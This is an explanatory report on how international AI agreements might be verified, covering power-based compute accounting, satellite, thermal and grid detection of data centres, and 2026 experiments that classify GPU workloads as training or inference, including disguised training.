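Baker and colleagues wanted the sensors for "compute accounting". As with nuclear material, the verifier checks whether the total computing done matches what the operator declared. But there is no simple way to work out a chip's computing speed from its power draw. Accelerators may reach less than 1% of their peak speed or around 90%, depending on the program and the hardware. Sastry and colleagues' point that computing power is easy to measure therefore applies better to the number of chips than to the work they do.

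Baker and colleagues described three ways around this. The simplest is to put an electricity meter on each server's supply and count the hours for which the chips are active. The verifier then estimates how many of those hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that an efficient program would reach. Suppose 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, are active for 30 days, or 720,000 hours in total. The operator declares 1.17 × 10^24 FLOP of training. If the verifier assumes 50% utilisation, this explains 650,000 hours and leaves about 10% unexplained. The operator could be hiding something, or its software might simply reach only 45%. Baker and colleagues suggested that the verifier could help honest operators improve their software, which would cut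 their power bills too.

Another way to estimate how much computing a chip has done is to multiply the energy it used by the number of operations it performs per joule. That number depends on the type of arithmetic, the use of memory, the clock speed and the temperature. Meta found that the speed of Llama 3's training varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

Chips also often repeat calculations during training because this can be more efficient than storing the results. Scher and Thiergart gave the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP in which the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. The verifier cannot tell from energy use alone whether the extra 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP was repetition or undeclared work. The verifier could forbid repetition, but that would make training much less efficient. The method is better suited to inference, which normally involves no repetition.

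The remaining option resembles the signature approach but needs finer measurements. The verifier predicts the declared work's pattern of power use and data traffic, either by running the work on similar chips in a trusted cluster or by modelling it. Only hours that match the pattern count as explained. Baker and colleagues thought merely distinguishing training from inference was too coarse to settle any of the four points, and listed it as a supplement. It might still help with a narrower treaty that restricted only training, because inspectors could concentrate on the chips used for training.

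The operator's accelerators would need no special security features, so engineers could add the sensors to existing machines. Both sides would instead have to trust the sensors, so Baker and colleagues wanted simple designs that both had examined. The operator would check the sensors for hidden transmitters, and the verifier would use enclosures that show signs of tampering. Cameras and inspections would help rule out hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

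A sensor on every accelerator would give the smallest measurement errors but could require millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be cheaper, but it would also measure other equipment, whose energy use the verifier would have to estimate and subtract.

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues listed suitable sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures, reliable predictions of a program's power use and tests for forged declarations among the problems that still needed research. They judged that states could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until researchers made substantial progress. Even then, sensors would suit only an agreement that could tolerate a small share of unexplained computing. That share becomes more dangerous as developers learn to train capable models with less computation. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner than the chip-based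 and sensor-based layers.

### Trust, access and declarations

The proposals ask for different kinds of trust and access:

| Proposal | Trust in the chip | Access to the site | Dependence on declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | High, though inspectors check for tampering | Inspection of sampled chips, there or at a neutral site | High: a transcript of every run |
| *Governing Through the Cloud* | The cloud company relies on its own systems | The company already has it | Low: a reference for checking results |
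| Scher and Thiergart, classifier | Low with external sensors | Sensors | Low |
| Scher and Thiergart, signatures | Low with external sensors | Sensors and temporary access to code | Medium: the operator shows its permitted work |
| Baker and colleagues, analogue sensors | Low | Sensors, cameras and inspections | High: every large use of the chips |

Among the methods meant for rival states, only the classifier works without the operator's account of its own work, but its authors expected it to be the easiest for a state to fool. The other methods are more accurate because they require more information from the operator. They use emissions mainly to check what the operator has said, as inspectors use swipe samples at a declared nuclear plant.

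All three papers on international agreements draw on arms control. Shavit compared AI chips with centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, and suggested that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. Scher and Thiergart cited the START treaty's continuous monitoring of factory gates as a precedent for watching chips enter and leave data centres. Baker and colleagues proposed that inspectors read the sensors' logs on site under the owner's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do. They also included national intelligence, partly because the IAEA has often learned of violations from its member states.

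The comparison with nuclear arms control has limits. Baker and colleagues noted that nuclear inspectors have had decades to refine their methods, whereas AI verification is new and has to keep up with complex, fast-changing technology. AI models, unlike plutonium, can also be copied. Shavit pointed out that once a developer has trained a forbidden model, others can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

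Electricity is a much less specific clue than nuclear material, because almost every industry uses it. For this reason, Baker and colleagues preferred to keep track of chips. Scher and Thiergart agreed, partly because a developer may now be able to spread a large training run over many smaller sites instead of using one large building.

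## Finding undeclared data centres by power, heat and satellite images

A government that suspects a rival of training a model at a secret site can't attach sensors to the chips, but it can photograph buildings from orbit, look for waste heat and, where it has access, study electricity records and disturbances on the grid. A centrifuge plant uses too little power to stand out this way, but a large training run uses much more.

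### From operations to megawatts

This example uses a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, on Nvidia's H100. Faster accelerators are now on sale, but analysts still measure data centres in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would match a site's computing speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the H100's peak speed as 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. Real training is slower, so the example assumes 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about a fifth of the peak.

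Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts (MW), or 1 kilowatt each. By default, Epoch AI adds 20% for cooling and other losses at the largest cloud companies' sites and 40% elsewhere. At the higher figure, each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts. The calculation then has three steps:

- chip-hours = 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million
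- energy = 69 million chip-hours × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 97 gigawatt-hours (GWh)
- average power over 90 days = 97 GWh ÷ 2,160 hours ≈ 45 MW

Finishing in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips. Other assumptions change the result considerably:

| Case | Chips | Energy | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days, as above | 32,000 | 97 GWh | 45 MW |
| 30 days | 96,000 | 97 GWh | 135 MW |
| 180 days | 16,000 | 97 GWh | 23 MW |
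| 90 days, chips half as fast for the same power | 64,000 | 194 GWh | 90 MW |
| 90 days, chips twice as fast for the same power | 16,000 | 49 GWh | 23 MW |

A longer run spreads the same energy over more days, while a more efficient chip reduces the energy needed. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. That would be 2.7 times as much computing per watt. With the same improvement, the 45 MW run would need only about 17 MW. A verifier who looks for a fixed number of megawatts will therefore miss larger and larger runs as chips improve.

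### Buildings, cooling and substations

According to Epoch AI, three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. A large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

Cooling equipment is the most useful of the three, because a site needs enough of it to remove the chips' heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type and the number and size of its fans. An analyst counts the units and calculates

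computing power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where computing power means the electricity, in megawatts, that the computers and their network use. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. From these, the model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit document.

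The method is not always so accurate. According to product specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. The model's results were between 77% and 118% of the other estimates Epoch AI had for comparison. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model partly to fit those estimates, so it may do worse at new sites. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site that uses 45 MW, that range is about 32 to 63 MW.

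Larger errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size. It caught the mistake because it had other evidence about the site. For OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

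Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026. By 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that it included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably not secret, since the researchers concentrate on the United States and say they miss many sites below 100 MW. They start from news reports, company announcements and permits, and a verifier looking for an undeclared site would have fewer of these leads.

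Satellite pictures are better for checking claims about a known site than for finding an undeclared one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared pictures of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. On 21 April 2025 the builder reported that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from 3 April showed that the foundations were still unfinished. Pictures taken during construction can help an analyst estimate how many rows of computers a hall will hold. Once the roof is on, ordinary pictures cannot show the chips or what they are doing. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that such imagery is poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and that even some very large ones may look too generic to recognise.

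### Heat seen from orbit

A thermal camera can show whether equipment is running, which an ordinary photograph usually can't. The satellite company SatVu launched a thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. Its pictures show details down to about 3.5 metres, enough to make out buildings and some of the equipment around them. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), which uses a Bitcoin mine in Texas as its example, claims that heat reveals when a data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. That is plausible, but SatVu sells the pictures and gives no error rates.

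*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, March 2026) used coarser thermal data, from NASA measurements on a 500-metre grid. It reported that the ground around AI data centres warmed by an average of 2°C when they began operating, and that the effect reached up to 10 kilometres away. The finding is disputed. If servers really warmed the land that much, a verifier could look for hidden data centres in freely available data.

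A study of 12 data centres near Tokyo, led by Jiawei Jing, found almost no such warming. Harper (2026) reported in November, in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*, that the study followed the sites through 13 years of satellite data. At night, when server heat should be easiest to see, the surface directly at the buildings barely warmed, and the warming around clusters of them stayed below 0.3°C. By day the surface was about 2°C cooler than before, because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they had replaced. Warming on the scale that Marinoni and colleagues reported would take 6 to 43 times as much heat as the buildings can release.

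Jing's team also checked sites in dry and continental climates, where the ground warmed at night during construction, before any servers were running, as it does around new warehouses. A verifier who relied on regional warming might therefore mistake construction for computing. To learn about computing from heat, the verifier needs images sharp enough to distinguish the chillers and transformers from the roof and the car park.

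### Electricity records and private power stations

A utility can spot an unusually large customer in its records. Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, but a data centre's demand is high and fairly steady day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten found that many other customers have the same pattern, including metal smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cold stores. Cryptocurrency mines are especially similar. The US government has identified 137 of them, with an estimated total capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each, which is more than the 45 MW of the training run in the example. A state breaking a treaty is also unlikely to let its rival read the utility's records.

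More data centres now plan to generate their own electricity, so a utility's records will not show all the power they use. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counted 177 GW of gas power planned for data centres' own use, enough for 65% of American homes. Developers may not build all of it, or may not build it soon. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reported that New Mexico had blocked a gas pipeline for a 2.45 GW power plant at a data centre planned by OpenAI and Oracle. Cleanview judged from satellite images that the project would probably miss its 2027 opening date.

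Private power plants also create evidence. A gas turbine has an air inlet and exhaust stack that are recognisable in satellite pictures, and in the United States its owner needs an air-quality permit that often reveals how much power it can produce. Elon Musk's company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but aerial photographs commissioned by an environmental group in spring 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and by October a satellite picture showed 12. A treaty verifier would want to make similar checks, although in this case the data centre's location was already public.

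The exhaust is less revealing. Better Data Center Project estimates that the electricity for the AI company Anthropic's data centres will release about 1,050 pounds (476 kg) of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. At that rate, the 97 GWh run would release about 46,000 tonnes. But any gas-fired power station emits carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides, whether it supplies a data centre or a town, and no gas is a sign of AI training in the way that krypton-85 is a sign of plutonium separation.

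### Load swings on the grid

One signal does carry some information about the type of computing. Because the chips in a large training run work and wait together, the site's power use rises and falls with each step. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) describes it as a square wave with a frequency of

f = 1 / T

where T is the length of a training step in seconds. A step of 2.5 seconds produces a swing of 0.4 hertz, or 0.4 cycles per second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) adds that faster swings of 5 to 30 hertz can occur during the busy part of each cycle. Inference may cause smaller swings because fewer servers work in step.

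Engineers found such a rhythm without looking for training. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, report that a year of grid recordings from the Virginia utility Dominion contained swings at about 0.40 hertz. People first took them for a grid stability fault, but closer analysis traced them to the work cycle of computers. This suggests that a verifier with grid instruments could notice synchronised computing without entering the building. Swings at these frequencies can also travel across an entire interconnected grid, so the instruments might not have to be nearby, although the source is then harder to locate.

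A rhythm on the grid would still be weak evidence against a particular site, because other equipment also causes oscillations. Dominion recorded one of nearly 15 hertz that lasted about two hours, and the owner of the data centre responsible traced it to backup power units. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) cites a Texas grid official who compared the load of AI data centres to that of steel mills, whose demand also changes very quickly and by very large amounts. A recorder outside the fence also cannot always show why demand fell, since a switch to backup power can look the same as the end of a computing job. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of data-centre load switched to backup power after a single fault on a transmission line.

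Researchers also have few real recordings to learn from. Cheerla and Yogarathnam found that almost all simulation studies of these oscillations used artificial load patterns or ones derived from computers' own activity logs. Nobody appears to have published detection and false-alarm rates for recognising training from the grid. Utilities want to reduce these power swings, which can damage equipment and disturb other customers. Southern Company, a large American utility, limits a site's swings to 10 MW at frequencies from 0.1 to 5 hertz and to 2.5 MW from 5 to 55 hertz. As more utilities adopt such limits, even lawful training will become harder to recognise, so the absence of a rhythm will be weak evidence that a site isn't training AI.

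### Capacity is not purpose

In May 2021, police in the West Midlands of England raided a unit on an industrial estate that they believed was a cannabis farm. They suspected this because people visited at odd times, wiring and ventilation ducts were visible, and a police drone had picked up a lot of heat, according to *British cops thought they were busting a pot farm* (Meyer, 2021). Indoor cannabis farms give off heat because they use powerful lamps. The officers found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin, according to The Independent's *Police looking for cannabis farm find illegal crypto ‘mine’ instead*.

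The drone had detected real heat, and the police correctly inferred that something in the building used a great deal of power, but they were wrong about what it was for. They could find out only by going inside. Mining Bitcoin is legal in Britain, though this mine's operators were stealing power by bypassing the electricity supply.

Detecting AI training is harder, because users of an AI data centre may experiment on, train or run models there, as Epoch AI notes. Epoch AI often does not know who the users are. It lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site, for example, but marks this as speculative. If all 199,000 H100-equivalents there each sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two weeks. If they instead spent those two weeks running models to answer questions from the public, the building, cooling towers and substation would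 look the same from above.

A site's capacity limits how much training it could have done, so a verifier can rule out a very large run at a very small site. Capacity estimates would be even more useful under a treaty that required states to declare every data centre above a certain size, because an undeclared one would be a breach whatever its chips were doing. The verifier would only need enough outside evidence to justify an inspection, and the inspectors could then find out whether the building contained accelerators, Bitcoin miners or something else.

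### How small a site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, judged how well different methods would find sites of four sizes. For sites that nobody is trying to hide, their assessment is roughly as follows:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Satellite pictures | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Work | Work |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Work: the cooling plant is unusually large for the building | Work in part: other industries have similar loads |
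| 1,000 | 1 MW | Fail: the cooling looks like a hospital's or hotel's | Work in part |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fail: there is no distinctive equipment outside | Fail: millions of customers look similar |

The 10 MW boundary comes mainly from cooling. A site of that size can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, yet it may need the type of cooling tower normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Below 5 to 10 MW, these towers are uneconomical, and a small data centre uses the same air-cooled equipment as neighbouring buildings.

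Koopmanschap and Barten also relied on a test of Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies or more determined researchers might find smaller sites. The detection rate also doesn't show how many other buildings the program would mistake for data centres in a nationwide search, where only a tiny share of buildings are data centres.

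The compute limit that a treaty sets therefore matters a great deal. Four of the proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would forbid training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Under the earlier example's assumptions, a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP draws about 450 MW, which is hard to overlook. A run of the same length draws about 4.5 MW at 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and less than half a megawatt at 10^24. Satellite images are not reliable for finding sites that small, and a developer could reduce the power needed at each site by spreading a larger run over several.

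Sales records can narrow the search. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is about 30 times as many chips as the 10^26 FLOP run in the example needs, so it limits only very loosely what someone could be hiding. They believe nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that a state is deliberately concealing, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

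They conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of an AI treaty most likely to fail as the limit on computing falls. Tracking new chips from the factory depends less on the size of a site, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. If tracking worked, verifiers would only have to search for chips that had gone missing before the treaty began.

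## Experiments that detect training on a chip, 2026

A verifier who has found a data centre and gained access to it still has to work out what the chips are doing. The proposals of 2024 and 2025 relied mostly on earlier work with supercomputers. In 2026 several researchers tested detection methods on AI chips, first using readings from the chips themselves and then using a probe on the power cable. Most of them also tried to hide a training run, as an evasive operator might.

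### Timing a chip that nobody trusts

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, February 2026) covers the hardest case for a verifier, in which the operator may have tampered with both the chip and the computer around it. Any reading from the chip could then be false, so the verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, because a chip busy with other work takes longer to reply.

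Three kinds of puzzle keep the chip calculating. One requires many guesses in parallel, another a long chain of steps in strict order, and the third large matrix multiplications like those in an AI model. A T4, an older data-centre GPU, and an H100 both took longer to return answers when they were also running a language model. Larger models generally caused longer delays.

The fourth puzzle tests the chip's memory. The verifier fills much of it with random data, which nobody can compress, and at unpredictable moments asks for a calculation that has to read the data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip must fetch it over a slower connection:

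extra delay ≈ amount of data moved / speed of the connection

For instance, fetching 20 gigabytes over a connection that carries 50 gigabytes per second takes 0.4 seconds. Monfared and colleagues used 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100 and found that answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data had been moved out of the chip's memory. When they ran a model with 72 billion parameters on the same chip, some of the random data no longer fitted in memory and the answers came late.

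The puzzles show that a chip is in use, but not what it is being used for. Monfared and colleagues tested language models only during inference, and they did not set alarm thresholds or measure error rates. The calculating puzzles also use power and slow down lawful work. The memory test mostly avoids both problems, but it takes up memory that the operator would rather use. It might suit a verifier who only wants to confirm that chips declared idle are not running a large model.

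### Nine readings, once a second

In June, Rahman and Tajdari assumed that the chip's readings were true and asked how much a verifier could learn from them. Nvidia's GPUs report nine relevant quantities through standard software: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the chip and its computer. The readings do not include the model's parameters or data, and collecting them once a second does not noticeably slow the chip.

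The two researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre GPU. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Nearly half of the training runs (421) were disguised.

The detector cuts the readings into short windows, 30 seconds long in the main test. For each window it calculates 166 features, including average power, how much the power varies and how regularly it rises and falls. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies the work as AI or not. If it is AI, a second forest classifies it as training or inference. The second forest's inputs exclude the absolute levels of power and memory use, because these depend heavily on the chip and model.

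Rahman and Tajdari also showed that a single reading of a chip's ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic is not enough to identify training. Of 286 non-training configurations that they ran on an H100, 101 fell within the range typical of training. At any given moment, a chip that is processing long prompts or classifying large batches of images can look the same as one in training, so a detector has to use the way the readings change over time.

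Rahman and Tajdari published several success rates, which come from different tests:

| What the detector had to recognise | Result |
|---|---|
| New runs of kinds of work already among its examples | 98.2% correct |
| 18 kinds of disguise missing from its examples | 95.2% detected on average |
| The same 18, plus two kinds designed with inside knowledge of the detector | 92.2% detected on average |
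| Those two kinds alone | 87% and 43% detected |

The 98.2% figure covers both permitted work and training, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Some of the runs were disguised, but the detector had already learned from other runs with the same disguises. The remaining figures cover only disguised training, so they don't measure false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp later quoted 98.2% as the average against disguises the detector had not seen, but the correct figure is 92.2%.

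The detector also did worse than its averages against some disguises, catching fewer than 90% of windows for five of the 20 kinds. It caught only 59% for one of the five, although that disguise came from the first round of testing and used no inside knowledge.

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises and then added recordings of them to the detector's examples. The new disguises often worked at first. In the last round, the most successful ones got past the existing detector up to 94% of the time. Once the detector had learned from examples of a disguise, it caught every new run that used it. This is encouraging for a cloud company, which may see the same disguise from many customers, but less so for catching a state that hides one important training run, because the state will not provide examples in advance.

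Training across several chips was easier to detect. Even when the detector had no examples of the disguise, it recognised at least 99.6% of disguised training on machines with two or more GPUs, because chips that train a model together exchange data in distinctive patterns. This case matters more because no single chip could complete a run near the legal thresholds in a reasonable time. But the largest machine tested had eight GPUs, not thousands.

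The detector also worked well on new hardware. When trained on recordings from eight GPU models, it classified undisguised work on the ninth with more than 99% accuracy. A detector trained on only one consumer GPU did much worse, often scoring below 50% on data-centre chips. A verifier therefore needs example recordings from a range of chips, though not necessarily from the model it will monitor.

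All of these results depend on authentic readings. An operator who controls the software could report invented numbers or replay old readings from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari say three protections are necessary: the operator must be unable to change the readings inside the chip, the chip must sign each reading so that nobody can substitute or replay it, and the monitoring program must prove that its own code is unaltered. Monfared and colleagues point out that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log of its use. A cloud company is in a better position because it controls the software that reads its customers' chips.

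A meter outside the computer can partly check the GPU's own power readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared these readings with those of a smart plug at the wall, using one desktop computer and 49 kinds of work. For ordinary work, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for every additional watt the GPU reported. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts during some of the disguised runs, and the GPU's readings did not include this extra power.

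The recordings omit much of what a real data centre does, including inference for many simultaneous users and large-scale data processing. All the chips came from Nvidia, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters.

### What energy use can prove

Rahman and Tajdari think energy could become a more important clue as developers find ways around the others, because training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference.

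Total energy use proves little on its own, because a power meter cannot count tokens. Suppose inference takes one unit of energy per token and training takes three. A reading of three million units could come from training on one million tokens or inference on three million. A verifier who knows that the chip processed one million tokens can conclude that it did something besides inference. The operator could declare the number of tokens, but the verifier would need a way to check the declaration.

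Energy may be more useful for estimating the size of a run the verifier already knows is training. A researcher in Chicago tried this in 2026 on two small machines, using the chips' own power readings. On a palm-sized computer board, the estimates of total FLOP were off by 4.5% on average. On a pair of V100s, which are older data-centre GPUs, the typical error was 10% to 15%, depending on the method. A simple formula based on power alone was more accurate than one that also included readings of memory and network traffic.

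The researcher then altered some runs to mislead the estimate. The most effective alteration raised the typical error to about 25%, and the worst underestimate was 41%. A 41% underestimate would make a run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP appear to be just at California's threshold of 10^26. The tests used miniature runs on random tokens, and the same person designed both the estimator and the attempts to fool it.

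In October Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation a power meter could miss. They gave the verifier a considerable advantage by assuming that it had already confirmed the declared work. Their starting point is

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

where overhead is everything the chip draws apart from computing. A meter measures only the left-hand side. On an A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, one operation took anywhere from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule. Most of that range came from the format in which the chip stores numbers, and some from the values of the numbers. Even within one common format, the cost varied by a factor of two. Power with no declared work running ranged from 63 to 96 watts.

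A verifier has to accept any total that honest work could have produced, which leaves room for other work:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the declared work's energy + uncertainty in overhead) / lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Assuming the least favourable value for every unknown, Kimpson and colleagues found that the meter could miss 1.16 times as much computation as the chip could have done in the declared format over the whole period. The figure can exceed one because the chip computes faster in some number formats than in others.

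That worst case may be impossible in practice, because it assumes that every unknown is at its extreme at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also carried out real runs that did extra work while using the same energy as honest runs. The extra work reached 41% of the chip's capacity, so the true limit for this chip lies between 41% and 116%.

The upper limit falls from 1.16 to 0.34 if the verifier repeats the declared work on its own chips under the same conditions. It falls to about 0.07 if the hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the measured layers of a real language model, and to 0.059 with an additional assumption about overhead. But repeating the work helps very little unless the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chip, which no verifier can yet establish independently, and without it the limit stays at about one.

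Total energy is therefore weak evidence even when the operator truthfully describes its declared work. Kimpson and colleagues note that the pattern of power over time could help answer a different question, what kind of work the chip did.

### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp had tested that idea in September with a sensor that the operator's software cannot reach. Their probe was a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that clips around a cable. A changing current in the cable produces a voltage in the loop:

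V = M × rate of change of current

where V is the voltage and M is a constant that depends on the coil. A steady current produces no voltage, so the probe cannot measure how much energy a chip uses. It is good at following quick rises and falls. Gargiulo and Kulp took about ten million readings a second from a single H200, a recent data-centre GPU, in recordings five seconds long.

The experiments used 17 openly available language models with between 4 and 21 billion parameters. Each model was recorded ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training, for a total of 680 recordings. Another 250 recordings covered 25 other conditions, including sorting, scientific calculations and an idle chip.

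The detector calculates 30 features from each recording. Most describe how the signal divides between slow and fast fluctuations, and none depends on its overall strength. As in Rahman and Tajdari's system, one random forest separates AI from other work and another separates training from inference. Gargiulo and Kulp fitted the forests to recordings from some of the language models and tested them on the rest. The detector chose correctly among training, inference and other work 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

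Testing on unfamiliar models matters because a developer hiding its training would probably be using a model that no verifier has recorded. The detector could work on such models because the feature that best identified training was the optimiser update, which every training method in the tests shared. During the update, the chip's current dips briefly and the remaining fluctuations are mostly slow. A cheaper instrument might also detect this, since accuracy was still close to 95% with only about 38,000 readings a second.

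Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested each disguise with a detector that had been trained on ordinary work and the other three disguises. The detection rate was at least 99% for three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth (a 95% confidence range across the models).

They therefore added a second test, which searches recordings labelled as inference for the dip caused by an optimiser update. This raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98%. The test at first produced no false alarms because they had set its threshold so that it flagged none of the permitted recordings. When they set the threshold using some recordings and tested it on others, it produced a few false alarms.

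The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of all the model's parameters, on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp list speeds. A run that would have taken 30 days would take 42 to 97 days.

The inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts, not the token-by-token generation of answers. This made the test hard in one respect, because prompt reading is the part of inference that most resembles training. But leaving out answer generation is a weakness, because it has its own pauses for memory, and Gargiulo and Kulp did not test whether those pauses could cause false positives in the search for dips.

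The two approaches have different practical strengths:

| | On-chip telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari) | External probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Nine quantities, including power and memory use | Changes in supply current |
| Readings per second | 1 | About 10 million |
| Length of recording | 30 seconds in the main test | 5 seconds |
| Hardware tested | Nine GPU models, up to eight chips at once | One chip |
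| Access | A software connection | A sensor on the chip's power cable |
| Who could falsify it | The operator, unless the chip protects the readings | Someone who can physically reach the probe |

Gargiulo and Kulp think their faster readings make disguise substantially harder. Comparing their results with Rahman and Tajdari's does not settle this, because the two studies used different disguises, chips and recordings. On the most similar disguise, Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught 43%, and Gargiulo and Kulp's caught 48% to 88% before the second test. Most of the improvement came from the second test, which needs fast readings because one reading a second is too slow to capture a dip that lasts a fraction of a second.

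A verifier could also combine the two kinds of evidence. In the funding proposal *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, Rahman plans to repeat the experiments with a current probe, magnetic and temperature sensors, a thermal camera and microphones.

### Learning only the permitted work

The detectors described so far learn from examples of training, including disguised training, so they may fail against a disguise missing from those examples. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the other approach that Scher and Thiergart had proposed two years earlier, in which the verifier records the permitted work and looks for anything that differs from it.

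Kimpson also used a current probe on an H200, but recorded continuously, for 23.4 hours in total. The permitted work consisted of generating answers, reading prompts and sitting idle. The method has five steps:

- The verifier makes a reference recording of the permitted work.
- A program cuts the recording into five-second windows and describes each one by 25 features, none of which depends on the strength of the signal.
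- An isolation forest learns from most of these windows what permitted work looks like.
- The verifier uses separate recordings of permitted work to set a threshold, so that 5% of their windows score above it.
- During monitoring, the program scores the latest five seconds once every second. It raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows are above the threshold.

An isolation forest works by cutting the data at random. A window in the middle of a dense group takes many cuts to separate from its neighbours, while an unusual one is soon alone. The score is

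score = 2^(−h / c)

where h is the average number of cuts that a window needs and c is the number for a typical point. A typical window scores 0.5, and one that needs half as many cuts scores 0.71. The threshold came out at 0.629. Nearly all the permitted windows scored below it, and training scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

The system flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, even under five kinds of disguise, although it had never learned from an example of training. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor on a held-out day of recordings, which contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden within permitted inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor was in alarm during every episode. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. In the others, the alarm started a median of 3 seconds after the episode began.

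It also raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. The one alarm came while it was idle. For the inference there were no alarms at all, but 28 minutes is too short to show that they are rare. If no alarm occurs, the highest rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is

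3 / hours observed = 3 / 0.475 ≈ 6.3 alarms per hour

Even a small fraction of that rate would be unworkable on thousands of chips. The day's recordings included no prompt reading, so Kimpson could not measure on fresh data how often prompt reading causes false alarms.

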